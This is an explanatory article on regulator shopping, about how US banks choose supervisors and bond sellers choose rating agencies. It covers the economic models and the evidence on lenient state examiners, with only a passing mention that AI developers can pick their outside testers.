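# Regulator shopping: what happens when the regulated choose their overseers, from banks and bonds to AI

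## What is regulator shopping, and who is able to choose an overseer?

Regulator shopping is the practice of choosing or changing an overseer in order to get more lenient treatment. An overseer here is any body, public or private, that examines, rates, audits or certifies another party. In the simplest case, two agencies apply the same rules but one tends to be more lenient, and the firm chooses which will examine it. US banks choose their overseer through the kind of licence they take out. Companies that sell bonds choose which agencies rate them. Some factories hire the inspectors who check them, and AI developers can often pick the outside bodies that test their models.

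An overseer is lenient if it tends to give better verdicts than another overseer would on the same facts. The facts must be the same because an agency whose banks all score well may be lenient or may just have good banks.

### What shopping and catering require

A firm can shop for a regulator only if a second regulator has the authority to oversee it and is willing to, and if switching doesn't cost more than it is worth. The regulators must also differ in leniency, and the firm must gain something from a more favorable verdict, such as lower costs, more freedom, or customers who would otherwise stay away.

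Firms can shop for an overseer without any overseer doing anything wrong. A strict agency and a mild one could each apply an honest standard for decades while firms move from one to the other. Catering occurs when an overseer relaxes its own standard to win or keep business, so it also requires that the overseer gain from being chosen. The gain is usually fees, but it might also be a bigger staff or more political weight.

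Arguments about regulator shopping often conflate the claims that overseers differ in leniency, that firms move to the lenient ones, and that overseers relax their standards to attract firms. Each claim needs its own evidence. Overseers can differ widely in leniency without any firm moving, because switching is inconvenient. Firms can move to a lenient overseer that never changed its standards. An agency can also relax its standards just enough to keep its banks, so that none leave and a count of departures misses the change.

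### How a US bank chooses its supervisor

A charter is the licence under which a US bank operates. Since 1863 the founders of a commercial bank have been able to choose between a national charter, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and a state charter, from a state government. Economists call this the dual banking system. The OCC supervises national banks, while a state bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. A state bank can choose its federal supervisor too. If it joins the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve supervises it; otherwise, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, does. State and federal examiners generally take turns examining state banks (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006, *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*). *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023) adds that a US financial firm's regulator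 typically depends on its charter rather than its activities, so two firms in much the same business can have different supervisors.

Savings institutions, or "thrifts", which traditionally took in household savings and made home loans, had a parallel system. From 1989 until 2011 their main federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OCC now supervises federally chartered thrifts.

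| Supervisor | Whom it examines | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | National banks and, today, federal savings associations | Fees from the institutions it supervises |
| State agencies | Banks with that state's charter | Mostly fees from those banks |
| Federal Reserve | State banks that join the Federal Reserve System | Interest on Treasury securities |
| FDIC | State banks that do not join | Deposit insurance funds |
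| OTS (until 2011) | Federal thrifts and state-chartered savings and loan associations | Fees from the institutions it supervised |

Banks do switch regulators. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, and 10.8 percent of banks switched at least once. About a third of the switches followed mergers, where two banks with different regulators had to settle on one. The new regulator has to approve the move, and no insured bank can leave federal oversight altogether, because the FDIC keeps backup authority over all of them and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them.

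National and state bank charters used to differ a good deal in what they allowed, but Congress and the federal supervisors removed most of those differences in the 1980s and early 1990s. According to Blair and Kushmeider, the two differences that still mattered by 2006 were that national banks could ignore certain state laws and that state banks paid less for supervision.

### Which supervisors live on fees

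A supervisory fee is the periodic payment a bank makes to its supervisor. The OCC gets no money from Congress, and according to the U.S. Treasury, about 96 percent of its funding comes from twice-yearly fees. Most state agencies also depend mainly on fees. When Blair and Kushmeider wrote, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not charge state banks for examinations.

This produces a large gap in fees. Blair and Kushmeider calculated that the OCC would have charged a hypothetical bank with $700 million in assets $159,000 a year in 2002. In the four states they compared, the state charge would have ranged from $35,000 in South Dakota to $62,500 in North Carolina. The gap probably exists because a state agency shares the work with a federal agency that doesn't charge the bank. The OCC (2001) had complained that this arrangement was a federal subsidy to state banks and gave banks a reason to avoid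 the national charter. The OCC had an obvious interest in making that argument, but Blair and Kushmeider worked for the FDIC, one of the agencies providing the alleged subsidy, and their figures also show the gap.

Fees also mean that a supervisor loses income when a bank leaves. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after its 1995 merger with Chemical Bank, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget, according to Rosen. When the successor bank returned to a national charter after its 2004 merger with Bank One, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue. Agencies therefore differ widely in how much financial reason they have to cater to banks. A state agency with one giant client has more to lose from a single departure than the OCC does. The FDIC has little money at stake, since banks with either charter pay premiums into its insurance fund. None of this establishes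 that any of these agencies relaxed a standard.

The OCC also oversees more assets than any of these other supervisors. According to its *About Us* page, it supervises 994 institutions holding $17.7 trillion, or 68 percent of US commercial banking assets.

### Examinations and the CAMELS rating

In an examination, a supervisor's staff review a bank's loans and other assets, its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), its earnings, and its ability to meet withdrawals. They also judge how well its managers control risk. They do some of this work at the bank and some remotely. Examiners visit every 12 months, or every 18 for banks that qualify, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. A rule of September 2026 could move up to 188 more community banks to the longer cycle, as Sanneh reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*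 (2026). The biggest banks have examiners assigned to them full time.

The examiners then give the bank a CAMELS rating, which scores it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components: its capital, the quality of its assets, its management, its earnings, its liquidity and how exposed it is to market movements. The bank also gets an overall score, called the composite. The system covers more than 8,500 institutions, including credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). A bank's directors and senior managers see its ratings, but these are kept confidential from the public, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a bank that changed charter got a better score for it.

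A bank would most like to avoid falling from a composite rating of 2 to a 3. Under the agencies' proposed definitions in the Federal Register (2026), a bank rated 2 is "fundamentally sound" and the supervisor's response is informal and limited. A 3 brings closer supervision than normal, possibly with enforcement action. At 4 failure is a distinct possibility, and at 5 it is highly probable. Good composite and management scores also count towards "well managed" status, which can let a bank expand into certain activities without asking first.

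A bad rating also costs a bank money directly. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* adds a surcharge of 50 percent for a bank rated 3 and 100 percent for one rated 4 or 5. A bank whose ordinary fee is $200,000 would pay $300,000 with a 3 and $400,000 with a 4 or 5. This gives the OCC a small incentive to rate harshly, because a bad rating brings in more money as long as the bank stays. The OCC says it adds the surcharge because weak banks cost more to supervise.

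Examiners probably have quite a lot of room to be lenient. Capital and earnings can be measured, but the management score depends heavily on opinion. The agencies' analysis of their ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had been the most influential component in setting the composite rating.

On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies agree common standards, finished its first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years. The new version ties scores more closely to risks that could materially damage a bank's finances. The council only recommends the changes, and each agency is responsible for adopting them (FFIEC, 2026). OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts a new one through its own process, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to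 CAMELS Rating System* (2026). If another agency adopts the changes sooner, a score of 2 will for a time be defined differently by different supervisors.

Lighter supervision by all regulators is different from regulator shopping. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC both told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, as Sanneh reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Because both agencies made the same change, a bank gains nothing from it by switching between them.

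### Credit ratings, and who pays for them

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The seller of a bond generally knows more about it than the buyers do, and buyers will pay more for a bond if a rating makes them less unsure of it. Ratings matter even more because regulation restricts some investors to bonds rated above a set minimum, known as investment grade. A bond rated just high enough to qualify can be sold to many more investors than one rated slightly lower.

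Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings. The industry then changed to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a bond pays for its rating. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) repeats the usual explanation, which is that photocopiers made ratings hard to sell because one subscriber could copy them for everyone else. Under issuer-pays, the firm that wants a good grade chooses the grader, and the grader earns money from being chosen, so the conditions for shopping and for catering can both hold.

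Rating shopping means seeking opinions from several rating agencies and publishing only the favourable ones. The seller of a structured product, a security built out of a pool of loans, proposes a design and asks an agency for a "shadow rating". This rating stays private unless the seller pays to make it official, so a seller who dislikes it can take the design to a competitor. Bond sellers can therefore see an agency's rating before choosing the agency, whereas a bank changing charter has to guess how its next examiner will judge it.

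That makes the required difference in leniency much easier to find. Suppose two agencies are honest and right on average, but on any given bond one grades a little high and the other a little low, and which one is higher varies from bond to bond. If sellers always publish the higher grade, published ratings will still be too high. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in a mathematical model that this can happen even when every agency reports truthfully. They do not deny that agencies may also inflate ratings to get business, but they argue that removing this conflict of interest would not be enough to remove the bias.

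### Other reasons to change overseer

Many switches have nothing to do with leniency. According to Rosen, bank managers who explain a switch generally cite new powers, lower compliance costs, or easier expansion across the country. HSBC's US bank, for example, changed its charter in 2004 to expand nationwide. These explanations call for a little skepticism, since no manager is likely to announce that the bank wanted a softer examiner.

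Three hypothetical cases show how the motives differ. A bank is shopping if it hears that its examiners are about to lower its rating from 2 to 3, notices that similar banks under the other charter have kept their 2s, and applies to convert. A state agency that gets a quarter of its income from one bank is catering if it lets a weak management score pass after the bank's lawyers mention converting, even if the bank never meant to leave. A bank with a large business in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) is choosing for expertise if it takes a national charter because the OCC has derivatives specialists on its staff, and it may well get a tougher examination as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* lists more specialised regulators as one advantage of having several, and the danger of a "race to the bottom" in standards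 as a disadvantage.

Saving money is the hardest motive to separate from seeking leniency. The two are distinct when a regulator simply lowers its fees. The OCC is cutting its main fee rates by 25 percent for 2027, and Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026) lists encouraging new entrants among the reasons, alongside a growing surplus. The agency is competing on price, but a bank that joins for the discount is not shopping for leniency, because a lower fee does not mean a lower standard. The motive is less clear when a bank wants to save on "compliance costs", as Chase Manhattan did when it moved in 1995. These include the fee, but also the staff time and legal work needed to satisfy an examiner. A less demanding examiner reduces those costs, so a bank can truthfully say that it moved to save money and still have moved towards leniency. The motive is also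 in doubt in the best-known suspected case, the mortgage lender Countrywide's move to the OTS in 2007.

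## Why might competition among overseers make them lenient, or make them better?

Economists, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether letting banks choose their supervisors makes supervision worse. Much of their disagreement is over who pays when a supervisor has been too lenient.

### The case against choice

The best-known warning that competition can make overseers lenient is Burns (1974), *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*. Burns, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told a bankers' convention that the structure of US supervision fostered "competition in laxity". He said agencies competed subtly, "sometimes to relax constraints, sometimes to delay corrective measures", and treated it as common knowledge that banks sometimes played them off against one another. The two largest bank failures in US history had happened within a year, and banks' capital and loss reserves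 had fallen from almost 9 percent of assets in 1960 to about 6.5 percent in 1973.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. An agency gains from overseeing more or larger banks, and loses when they leave.
2. Some banks will move to get a more lenient examiner.
3. An agency can relax its standard for some time before outsiders notice.
4. Somebody other than the bank and the agency bears much of the cost if the bank then fails.

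Without deposit insurance, lenient supervision would be little worse than cheap supervision, because depositors would avoid a bank whose supervisor let it take foolish risks. Insured depositors have little reason to ask who examines their bank. *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* (Butler and Macey, 1988) applied this argument to the cash that banks must hold in reserve. A state that set a low requirement got more local lending at lower interest rates, while the Federal Reserve and the national insurance fund bore the added risk.

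Burns gave no example of an agency relaxing a rule to keep a bank, and he ran one of the competing agencies. He also granted that the rivalry might once have been useful, because it loosened over-cautious rules left over from the Great Depression. If rivalry weakens needless rules as well as useful ones, we can't conclude that an agency did harm just because it loosened a rule. Burns thought the useful period was over. He leaned towards a substantial reorganization, and did not think that checks and balances required letting banks choose their regulators.

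### The case for choice

Defenders of choice worry more about a supervisor with no rivals. Their argument also has premises that one can check:

1. A supervisor without rivals has little reason to hold down its fees, drop pointless paperwork or overrule an unreasonable examiner.
2. If banks can leave cheaply, each of those failings costs it banks.
3. A bank failure embarrasses the supervisor, so no agency will go far in relaxing the standards that protect depositors.

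If all three hold, competition mostly removes waste and leaves safety alone. The legal scholar Kenneth Scott made the standard version of this argument in 1977. According to Butler and Macey, Scott thought an agency would hesitate to raise its safety standards alone because it might lose banks, or to lower them alone because it might be blamed if banks failed. Standards would therefore tend to stay the same. That is reassuring only if they were right to begin with, and agencies' reluctance to raise them is a problem when banks are becoming riskier, as Burns believed they were.

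A regulator could save a bank far more by requiring less paperwork than by trimming its supervisory fee. The direct cost of regulation is generally under $4 per $10,000 of a bank's assets, according to *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (Rosen, 2001). Estimates of the total cost, including indirect costs, run from 5 to 15 percent of a bank's expenses other than interest.

Rosen added a motive that both sides had mostly ignored: an examiner may want as little work and career risk as possible. A bank that does the same thing every year is easy to examine, while one that moves from farm loans into commercial property gives its examiner a new business to learn and more risk of blame. The examiner can discourage the change by insisting that the bank set aside more money against losses, which reduces its reported profit, or by lowering its CAMELS rating. If the change was a good one, discouraging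 it also hurts the public, and the bank's ability to switch agencies is a remedy.

The quiet-life hypothesis is easy to confuse with ordinary caution. An examiner who wants a quiet life resists any change, even one that would make a bank safer, while a cautious examiner resists changes that make it riskier. Caution can also be selfish, since Congress may criticise a supervisor after a failure even if the original decision was sensible.

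A milder case for letting banks choose their regulator is that they may sort themselves among agencies with different specialities. Rosen borrowed this idea from the economist Charles Tiebout, whose 1956 model had towns offering different bundles of public services and residents moving to the town whose bundle they liked.

The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* points to Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that got into trouble in the financial crisis although it had no choice of regulator. Most developed countries had only one bank supervisor, and many of them had a crisis anyway. This is good evidence that supervision can fail without competition, but much weaker evidence about whether competition made things worse where it existed.

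### Was there any real competition?

Both arguments assume that the agencies compete. Butler and Macey argued that state and federal bank regulators mostly did not. They started from four conditions that economists set for competition between governments to produce good rules. Firms must be able to move cheaply, each government must be free to write the rules it likes, the consequences of those rules must fall on its own territory, and lawmakers must respond when firms leave. They thought US banking failed these tests badly.

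A bank in 1988 could not shop among the states for a charter, and switching between a state charter and a national one was slow and uncertain. Butler and Macey then named five forces that kept the choice from mattering much:

- Congress can override state law, so it can cancel any advantage that a state offers.
- Banks need federal deposit insurance to compete, and the FDIC attaches uniform conditions to it.
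- Federal law kept banks from branching across state lines, which split the country into more than fifty separate markets.
- Courts held national banks to state law on matters such as opening branches, so a state that relaxed those rules helped national banks as much as its own.
- Thirty-three states had "wild card" laws, which automatically gave state banks any new power that national banks received.

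Their best example is from the late 1970s, when banks were leaving the Federal Reserve System at record rates, largely because it made members hold reserves that earned no interest. If regulators compete, the Federal Reserve should have lowered its requirement. Instead, in 1980 Congress extended federal reserve requirements to all institutions that took the relevant kinds of deposits, whichever charter they held.

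Butler and Macey concluded that the regulators behaved more like a stable cartel, a group of sellers who agree not to undercut each other. Each market had only two suppliers of charters, each could easily see what the other offered, and the federal government could punish a state that undercut it. They knew of one notorious exception, James Saxon, who as Comptroller of the Currency from 1961 to 1966 granted national charters much more freely than his predecessors. An unusual number of state banks converted during his term. Scott saw this as proof that the system was dynamic, but Butler and Macey thought the fame of Saxon's term showed how rare such episodes were.

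Their argument is much stronger for written rules than for examiners' ratings. A cartel holds together when its members can catch each other cheating. Rules are public, but CAMELS ratings are confidential and depend partly on judgment, so an agency that gave weak managers a satisfactory 2 would be hard to catch, and none of the five forces does much to prevent this.

Butler and Macey did not regret the lack of competition under the law of the time, either. The FDIC then charged every bank the same rate for deposit insurance, regardless of risk, and they agreed with Burns that real competition on those terms would be competition in laxity. They wanted Congress to make risky banks pay more and to let banks branch across state lines, after which they thought competition might do some good. Both changes came in the 1990s. A bank now pays for part of the risk it adds, which weakens the case against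 letting banks choose their regulator but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to measure the risk.

### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, honest ratings still mislead because sellers publish only the best ones. The core of the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose an agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high or one notch too low, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+. A single rating is then right on average. If the seller asks two such agencies, whose errors are independent, and publishes only the higher rating, that rating is too high three times in four, because it is too low only when both agencies rate the bond too low. The average error is half a notch upwards. With three agencies, the published rating is too high seven times in eight, and the average error grows to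 three quarters of a notch.

Real errors vary in size, and Skreta and Veldkamp assume that they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which measures how far a typical rating is from the truth. The higher of two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, and the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the higher rating is too high by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average. The table gives this bias in notches.

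| Opinions sought, best one published | σ = half a notch | σ = one notch | σ = two notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Three | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.69 |

Reading down a column shows why more competition can make ratings worse. Each new agency gives the seller another rating to choose from, though the bias grows only if the seller requests that rating. Reading across shows the effect of complexity, which the model defines as how much honest ratings of an asset vary. Agencies may nearly agree on an ordinary company's bond but may differ widely on a security built from thousands of mortgages, in which case the most favorable rating is further from the truth.

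Complexity also affects whether the seller wants to hide an estimate. Publishing a second opinion makes buyers less uncertain, and they pay more for an asset they are surer of. In a case close to the paper's numerical example, without fees or interest, buyers expect an asset to pay 10, and two agencies estimate 10.5 and 9.5. If the seller publishes only the higher estimate, buyers raise their expectation to 10.17, subtract 0.83 for risk, and pay 9.33. If the seller publishes both, buyers still expect 10 but subtract only 0.63, and pay slightly more, 9.38. If the estimates are instead 11 and 9, publishing both still brings 9.38, but publishing only the higher one brings 9.50, so the seller hides the lower one.

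Sellers therefore benefit from hiding ratings when raters disagree. For a very simple asset, a second rating may not be worth its fee, but leaving it out hardly matters because the two would nearly agree. For an extremely complex asset, ratings contain so little information that sellers stop buying them, which also removes the bias. In between, a seller who plans to shop may even prefer to design a more complex asset, because it gives them a wider range of ratings to choose from.

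The model's weak point is its assumption that buyers take each published rating at face value. If buyers understood that sellers choose which ratings to publish, they would treat a missing rating as a bad one, and sellers would have to publish everything. Skreta and Veldkamp reply that buyers had learned from years of simple bonds, on which shopping did little harm. Sales of collateralized debt obligations, a complex type of security, rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006, and buyers would have needed a long run of results to discover that the old lesson no longer applied. This could plausibly explain a bias that lasts a few years, but it is a poor explanation for one that lasts decades in a market full of professionals.

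Compulsory disclosure removes the bias because the seller can no longer choose which opinions to publish. In the coin-flip version with two agencies, the average published error is +1 when both are high, −1 when both are low and 0 in the two split cases, so it averages zero overall. In an earlier draft, Skreta and Veldkamp specify that the seller must decide how many opinions to get before seeing any of them. This matters because a seller who could stop after one high opinion, and ask for a second only after a low one, would publish everything and still show an average a quarter of a notch too high. Buyers could correct for this if they knew the stopping rule.

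### When a rater gives way

The raters in that model never lie, but *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models raters that can lie and examines when lying is profitable.

In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency gets a private signal that is usually right, then reports Good or Bad. The seller pays only if it publishes the report, and no seller wants to publish a Bad one, so an honest agency earns nothing when the signal is bad. If the agency reports Good anyway, it collects the fee. But if the investment then defaults, buyers discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, so it loses all its future profits.

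The agency therefore inflates when

fee > (probability that the signal is right) × (probability that a bad investment defaults) × (value of future profits).

Suppose the signal is right 90 percent of the time, bad investments default 20 percent of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $10 million. The expected loss from a lie is 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million. If the fee is $1 million, the agency tells the truth. If the fee is $3 million, it lies every time it gets a bad signal, so it rates everything Good.

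The fee an agency can charge for such a rating depends on how many investors are trusting. Trusting investors in the model take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on the result. The rest are sophisticated and know when the agency is inflating a rating. Suppose a seller could earn $13 million from an unrated investment, or $20 million with a Good rating if every investor were trusting. Sophisticated investors won't pay the higher price. If 70 percent of investors are trusting, the seller earns $14 million, so the inflated rating is worth at most $1 million to it, too little to tempt the agency. At 80 percent, the seller earns $16 million and can pay the agency up to $3 million, which is enough.

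A boom lowers the expected loss from a lie. If only 8 percent of bad investments default while times are good, that loss falls to $720,000, and the agency will lie for $1 million. Bolton and colleagues also expect more investors to be trusting in a boom, since checking seems less worthwhile when little goes wrong. The end of a boom is especially dangerous, because the agency expects less future business and so has less to lose. Large or regular clients also make lying more tempting, in good times or bad, because more money depends on keeping them happy.

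A second agency reduces the fee each can charge, because a second Good rating adds less than the first, and the smaller fee makes dishonesty less tempting. But it also reduces the future profits each would lose if caught. In a two-period version of the model, the two effects cancel exactly, so an agency with a rival is no more honest than one without.

A second agency also gives the seller a second chance at a Good rating. If both agencies are honest and each is right 90 percent of the time, a bad investment gets a Good rating from a single agency 10 percent of the time, but from at least one of the two 19 percent of the time. When the agencies disagree, their ratings together provide no information about the investment, yet trusting investors see only the Good one and buy too much. The second agency also helps good investments, which fail to get any Good rating only 1 percent of the time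 instead of 10. Bolton and colleagues find that the harm outweighs this benefit if enough investors are trusting, so one honest agency is then better than two. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

Other theorists have reached different answers by changing what the agencies care about, so theory alone does not settle whether a second overseer helps. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also sets reputation against fees, and finds that agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly. In a model by Bizzotto, sellers can work to improve what they sell, and competing agencies can get them to work harder than a monopoly does, as long as the agencies don't care much about their reputations.

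### What to look for in the evidence

The theories do at least differ in what they lead one to expect.

| Theory | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Competition in laxity | Banks that switch take more risk and earn no more for it, and agencies soften when banks might leave |
| Quiet life | Banks that are changing their business switch more often, even those becoming safer, and do better afterwards |
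| Sorting by speciality | Banks do better after a switch, and the changes they make depend on which agency they join |
| Regulators as a cartel (Butler and Macey) | The agencies' rules stay close together, and threats to leave change little |
| Shopping among honest raters (Skreta and Veldkamp) | Published ratings are too high where agencies disagree most, though no agency has changed its standard |
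| Inflation for fees (Bolton and colleagues) | Agencies' own standards fall in booms and for their largest clients, even where there is only one agency |

A change in a bank's risk after it switches regulators is not enough to tell which theory is right. If the bank becomes riskier and also earns more, it may have escaped an examiner who was too cautious. If it becomes riskier without earning more, the new regulator looks lax, but Rosen pointed out another possibility. Managers of a declining bank may gamble to save their jobs, and they may switch because a new examiner knows less about the bank. The new agency could be just as strict and still miss the gambling. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, tested several of these predictions on banks that switched.

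The most useful evidence on ratings comes from bonds that every agency rated publicly. Shopping can have had little effect on those ratings, because the seller hid none of them. If they are still too high on average, and bad luck cannot explain it, the more likely cause is that the agencies lowered their standards.

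## Do state and federal examiners judge the same bank differently?

Between 1996 and 2010, state examiners gave the same US banks slightly but consistently better ratings than federal examiners did. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found this in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) by using a rule that makes state and federal examiners take turns examining them. Comparing the agencies' average ratings would have shown little, because banks choose their charters.

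The study appeared as a working paper in January 2012, a revised manuscript in April 2013 and a journal article in 2014. The main finding stayed the same, but the explanation and some of the numbers changed after the first version.

### The rotation rule

Congress made regular federal examinations compulsory in 1991. State banks were also examined by their own states, so a state bank could face two examinations in a year. To cut this duplication, the Riegle Act of 1994 opened the way for federal agencies to accept a state examination in place of their own. By early 1996, examiners in the great majority of states were taking turns with the FDIC or the Federal Reserve.

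Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination rotate between state and federal examiners, and the Federal Reserve also excludes banks with $10 billion or more in assets. The FDIC alternated fully separate examinations with state regulators only at banks with less than $250 million in assets. At larger banks, the FDIC and the state regulator both sent staff, and one of them led the examination.

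The ideal way to compare state and federal examiners would be to have both rate the same bank independently on the same day. Rotation comes fairly close. The two take turns on a fixed schedule, so federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive just as a bank gets into trouble. Over thousands of banks and 15 years, both should see the same mix of good and bad times. If federal ratings are still worse, the likely cause is the examiner.

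Agarwal and colleagues estimated the difference with a regression that amounts to this:

rating = the bank's usual level + the national level that quarter + β × (1 if a federal agency led, 0 if the state did) + chance

The first term removes the effect of anything permanently good or bad about the bank, and the second removes the effect of national events such as the 2008 crisis. β is the average gap that remains between federal and state ratings of the same bank. If a bank got a 2 in two federal examinations, and a 1 and a 2 in the state examinations in between, its gap would be half a point.

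The sample has 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks. State banks made up about 80 percent of US commercial banks in those years but held only 38 percent of the assets, so the banks in the sample are mostly small. The two groups had similar ratings at the start, averaging 1.54 for banks that began the period with the FDIC and 1.55 for those that began with a state examiner.

### What changes with the examiner

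Federal examiners rated banks an average of 0.095 points worse than state examiners did on the five-point scale, equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full point worse. This gap is large for a rating that seldom changes, and equals about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. It was almost the same for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The gap was widest for management, the most subjective score, and narrowest for liquidity.

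The raw counts of rating changes in the 2013 manuscript show the same pattern.

| Rating change | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, banks rotating with the Federal Reserve | 476 (73%) | 179 (27%) |
| Downgrades, banks rotating with the FDIC | 3,189 (60%) | 2,102 (40%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse, all banks | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades, all banks | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

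Agarwal and colleagues say that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. That slightly overstates the ratio for all downgrades, which is 1.6 to 1. For downgrades to 3 or worse, which matter most to a bank, the ratio is 2.2 to 1.

State examiners also partly reversed federal examiners' rating changes. The average bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points at a federal examination, then improved by about 0.05 at the next state examination. This claim is less secure than the main one, because *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), the first version of the paper, reported that a federal downgrade did not predict a state upgrade at the next examination and that state ratings mostly settled around the federal ones.

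Banks' accounts changed with the examiner too. While a federal agency was in charge, the average bank reported slightly more bad loans (1.20 percent of loans instead of 1.16), a slightly lower return on assets and slightly more capital. Lending grew at the same rate under state and federal examiners. Federal examiners probably made banks admit to losses that state examiners would have let them put off. Some banks began adjusting up to two quarters before the federal visit, so the difference in standards may be larger than the difference in ratings.

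The start of the rotation provides a second test. When banks went from a federal examination every cycle to one every other cycle, their ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to those of similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed. Their reported bad loans also fell. This is roughly what we would expect if a more lenient examiner had taken over half the examinations.

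### Did leniency do any harm?

The gap between state and federal examiners could mean that state examiners were too lenient or that federal examiners were too harsh. To help tell which, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the gap was wider where banks did badly.

The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 percent wider in states with a bank failure rate one standard deviation higher. It was also wider where the assets of troubled banks sold at steeper discounts and where banks had repaid less of the money they received in the 2008 federal bailout, although the link to repayment was statistically weak. When the regression included all these measures together with the share of "problem banks", the links to failures and bailout repayment were no longer significant. A bank was more likely to become a problem bank later if its past federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared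 with its state ratings.

This last result is weaker than it looks because a problem bank is defined by a rating of 4 or 5, which is itself an examiner's opinion. If federal examiners were too hard on a bank, that would produce both the gap and the later bad rating. The comparisons between states have a weakness too, since a local recession could both make banks fail and lead state examiners to go easy on them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they could not treat these patterns as causal without further assumptions, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

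### Why were state examiners more lenient?

The 2013 manuscript tests several explanations by checking where the gap between federal and state ratings was widest. The percentages in this table are for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Explanation | What the authors measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State examiners protect the local economy | Unemployment and house prices | Gap about 50% wider with higher unemployment, 20% wider with weaker house prices |
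| State agencies lack skill or money | Training, experience, staff numbers, budgets | Gap about 10% wider with less spending on training, and wider with fewer experienced examiners; no link to staff numbers or budgets |
| Examiners hope for jobs in banking | Share of examiners who later worked in finance | Gap narrower where more examiners made the move |
| State government is corrupt | Convictions of officials, rankings of integrity | No link |
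| State agencies want to keep fees | Size of the bank, since larger banks pay more | Gap about 30% wider for larger banks |

Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. A state supervisor who marks down a struggling bank during a recession may reduce jobs and lending in the state, while a federal agency has less reason to care where those jobs are. Leniency for this reason is not catering, because the supervisor would have the same motive even if the bank could never switch regulators.

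The data don't support the third explanation, the "revolving door", which holds that examiners go easy on banks that might hire them. States whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that banks hire the most capable examiners. This is a rough test, because they took career histories from CVs on a networking site that not every examiner uses.

The paper's interpretation of the evidence on fees changed between versions, though the evidence barely did. The 2012 version suggested that state agencies might be lenient to keep fee-paying banks from leaving, and cited the wider gap at large banks as suggestive evidence. The 2013 version found the same pattern but noted that it fits several explanations, because large banks also employ more people, lend more and are harder to understand. It had no data on the fees themselves. The 2014 article attributes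 the gap to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to resources, and reports no support for self-interest among regulators. That conclusion is fair for the revolving door, but the study had no test that could separate leniency meant to keep fee-paying banks from the other explanations, so the question of fees remains open.

### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state bank regulators, answered the working paper with a seven-page letter in March 2012. CSBS (2012) objected to the paper's method and conclusions and complained that the researchers had never contacted a state regulator.

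The letter was right on some points. The working paper opened with the example of Washington Mutual, a huge savings institution that failed in 2008, but both of its regulators were federal. The letter also noted that the FDIC, whose banks made up 86 percent of the cases, had upgraded banks more often than state examiners, which does not look like simple harshness. That result reversed in the 2013 manuscript, where the FDIC's share of upgrades fell from 58 to 46 percent. This answers the objection, but it also suggests that the counts of upgrades are sensitive to the choice of sample.

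The letter's main objection was that state and federal examiners do not really work separately. Both often send staff, they discuss their findings, and in a joint examination they settle the rating together. Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported the same criticism from Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. In her view, the difference is in who signs the report and talks to the banker. But cooperation should make state-led and federal-led ratings more alike, so it cannot explain why they differ. The results also held without the larger FDIC banks, where joint examinations were standard.

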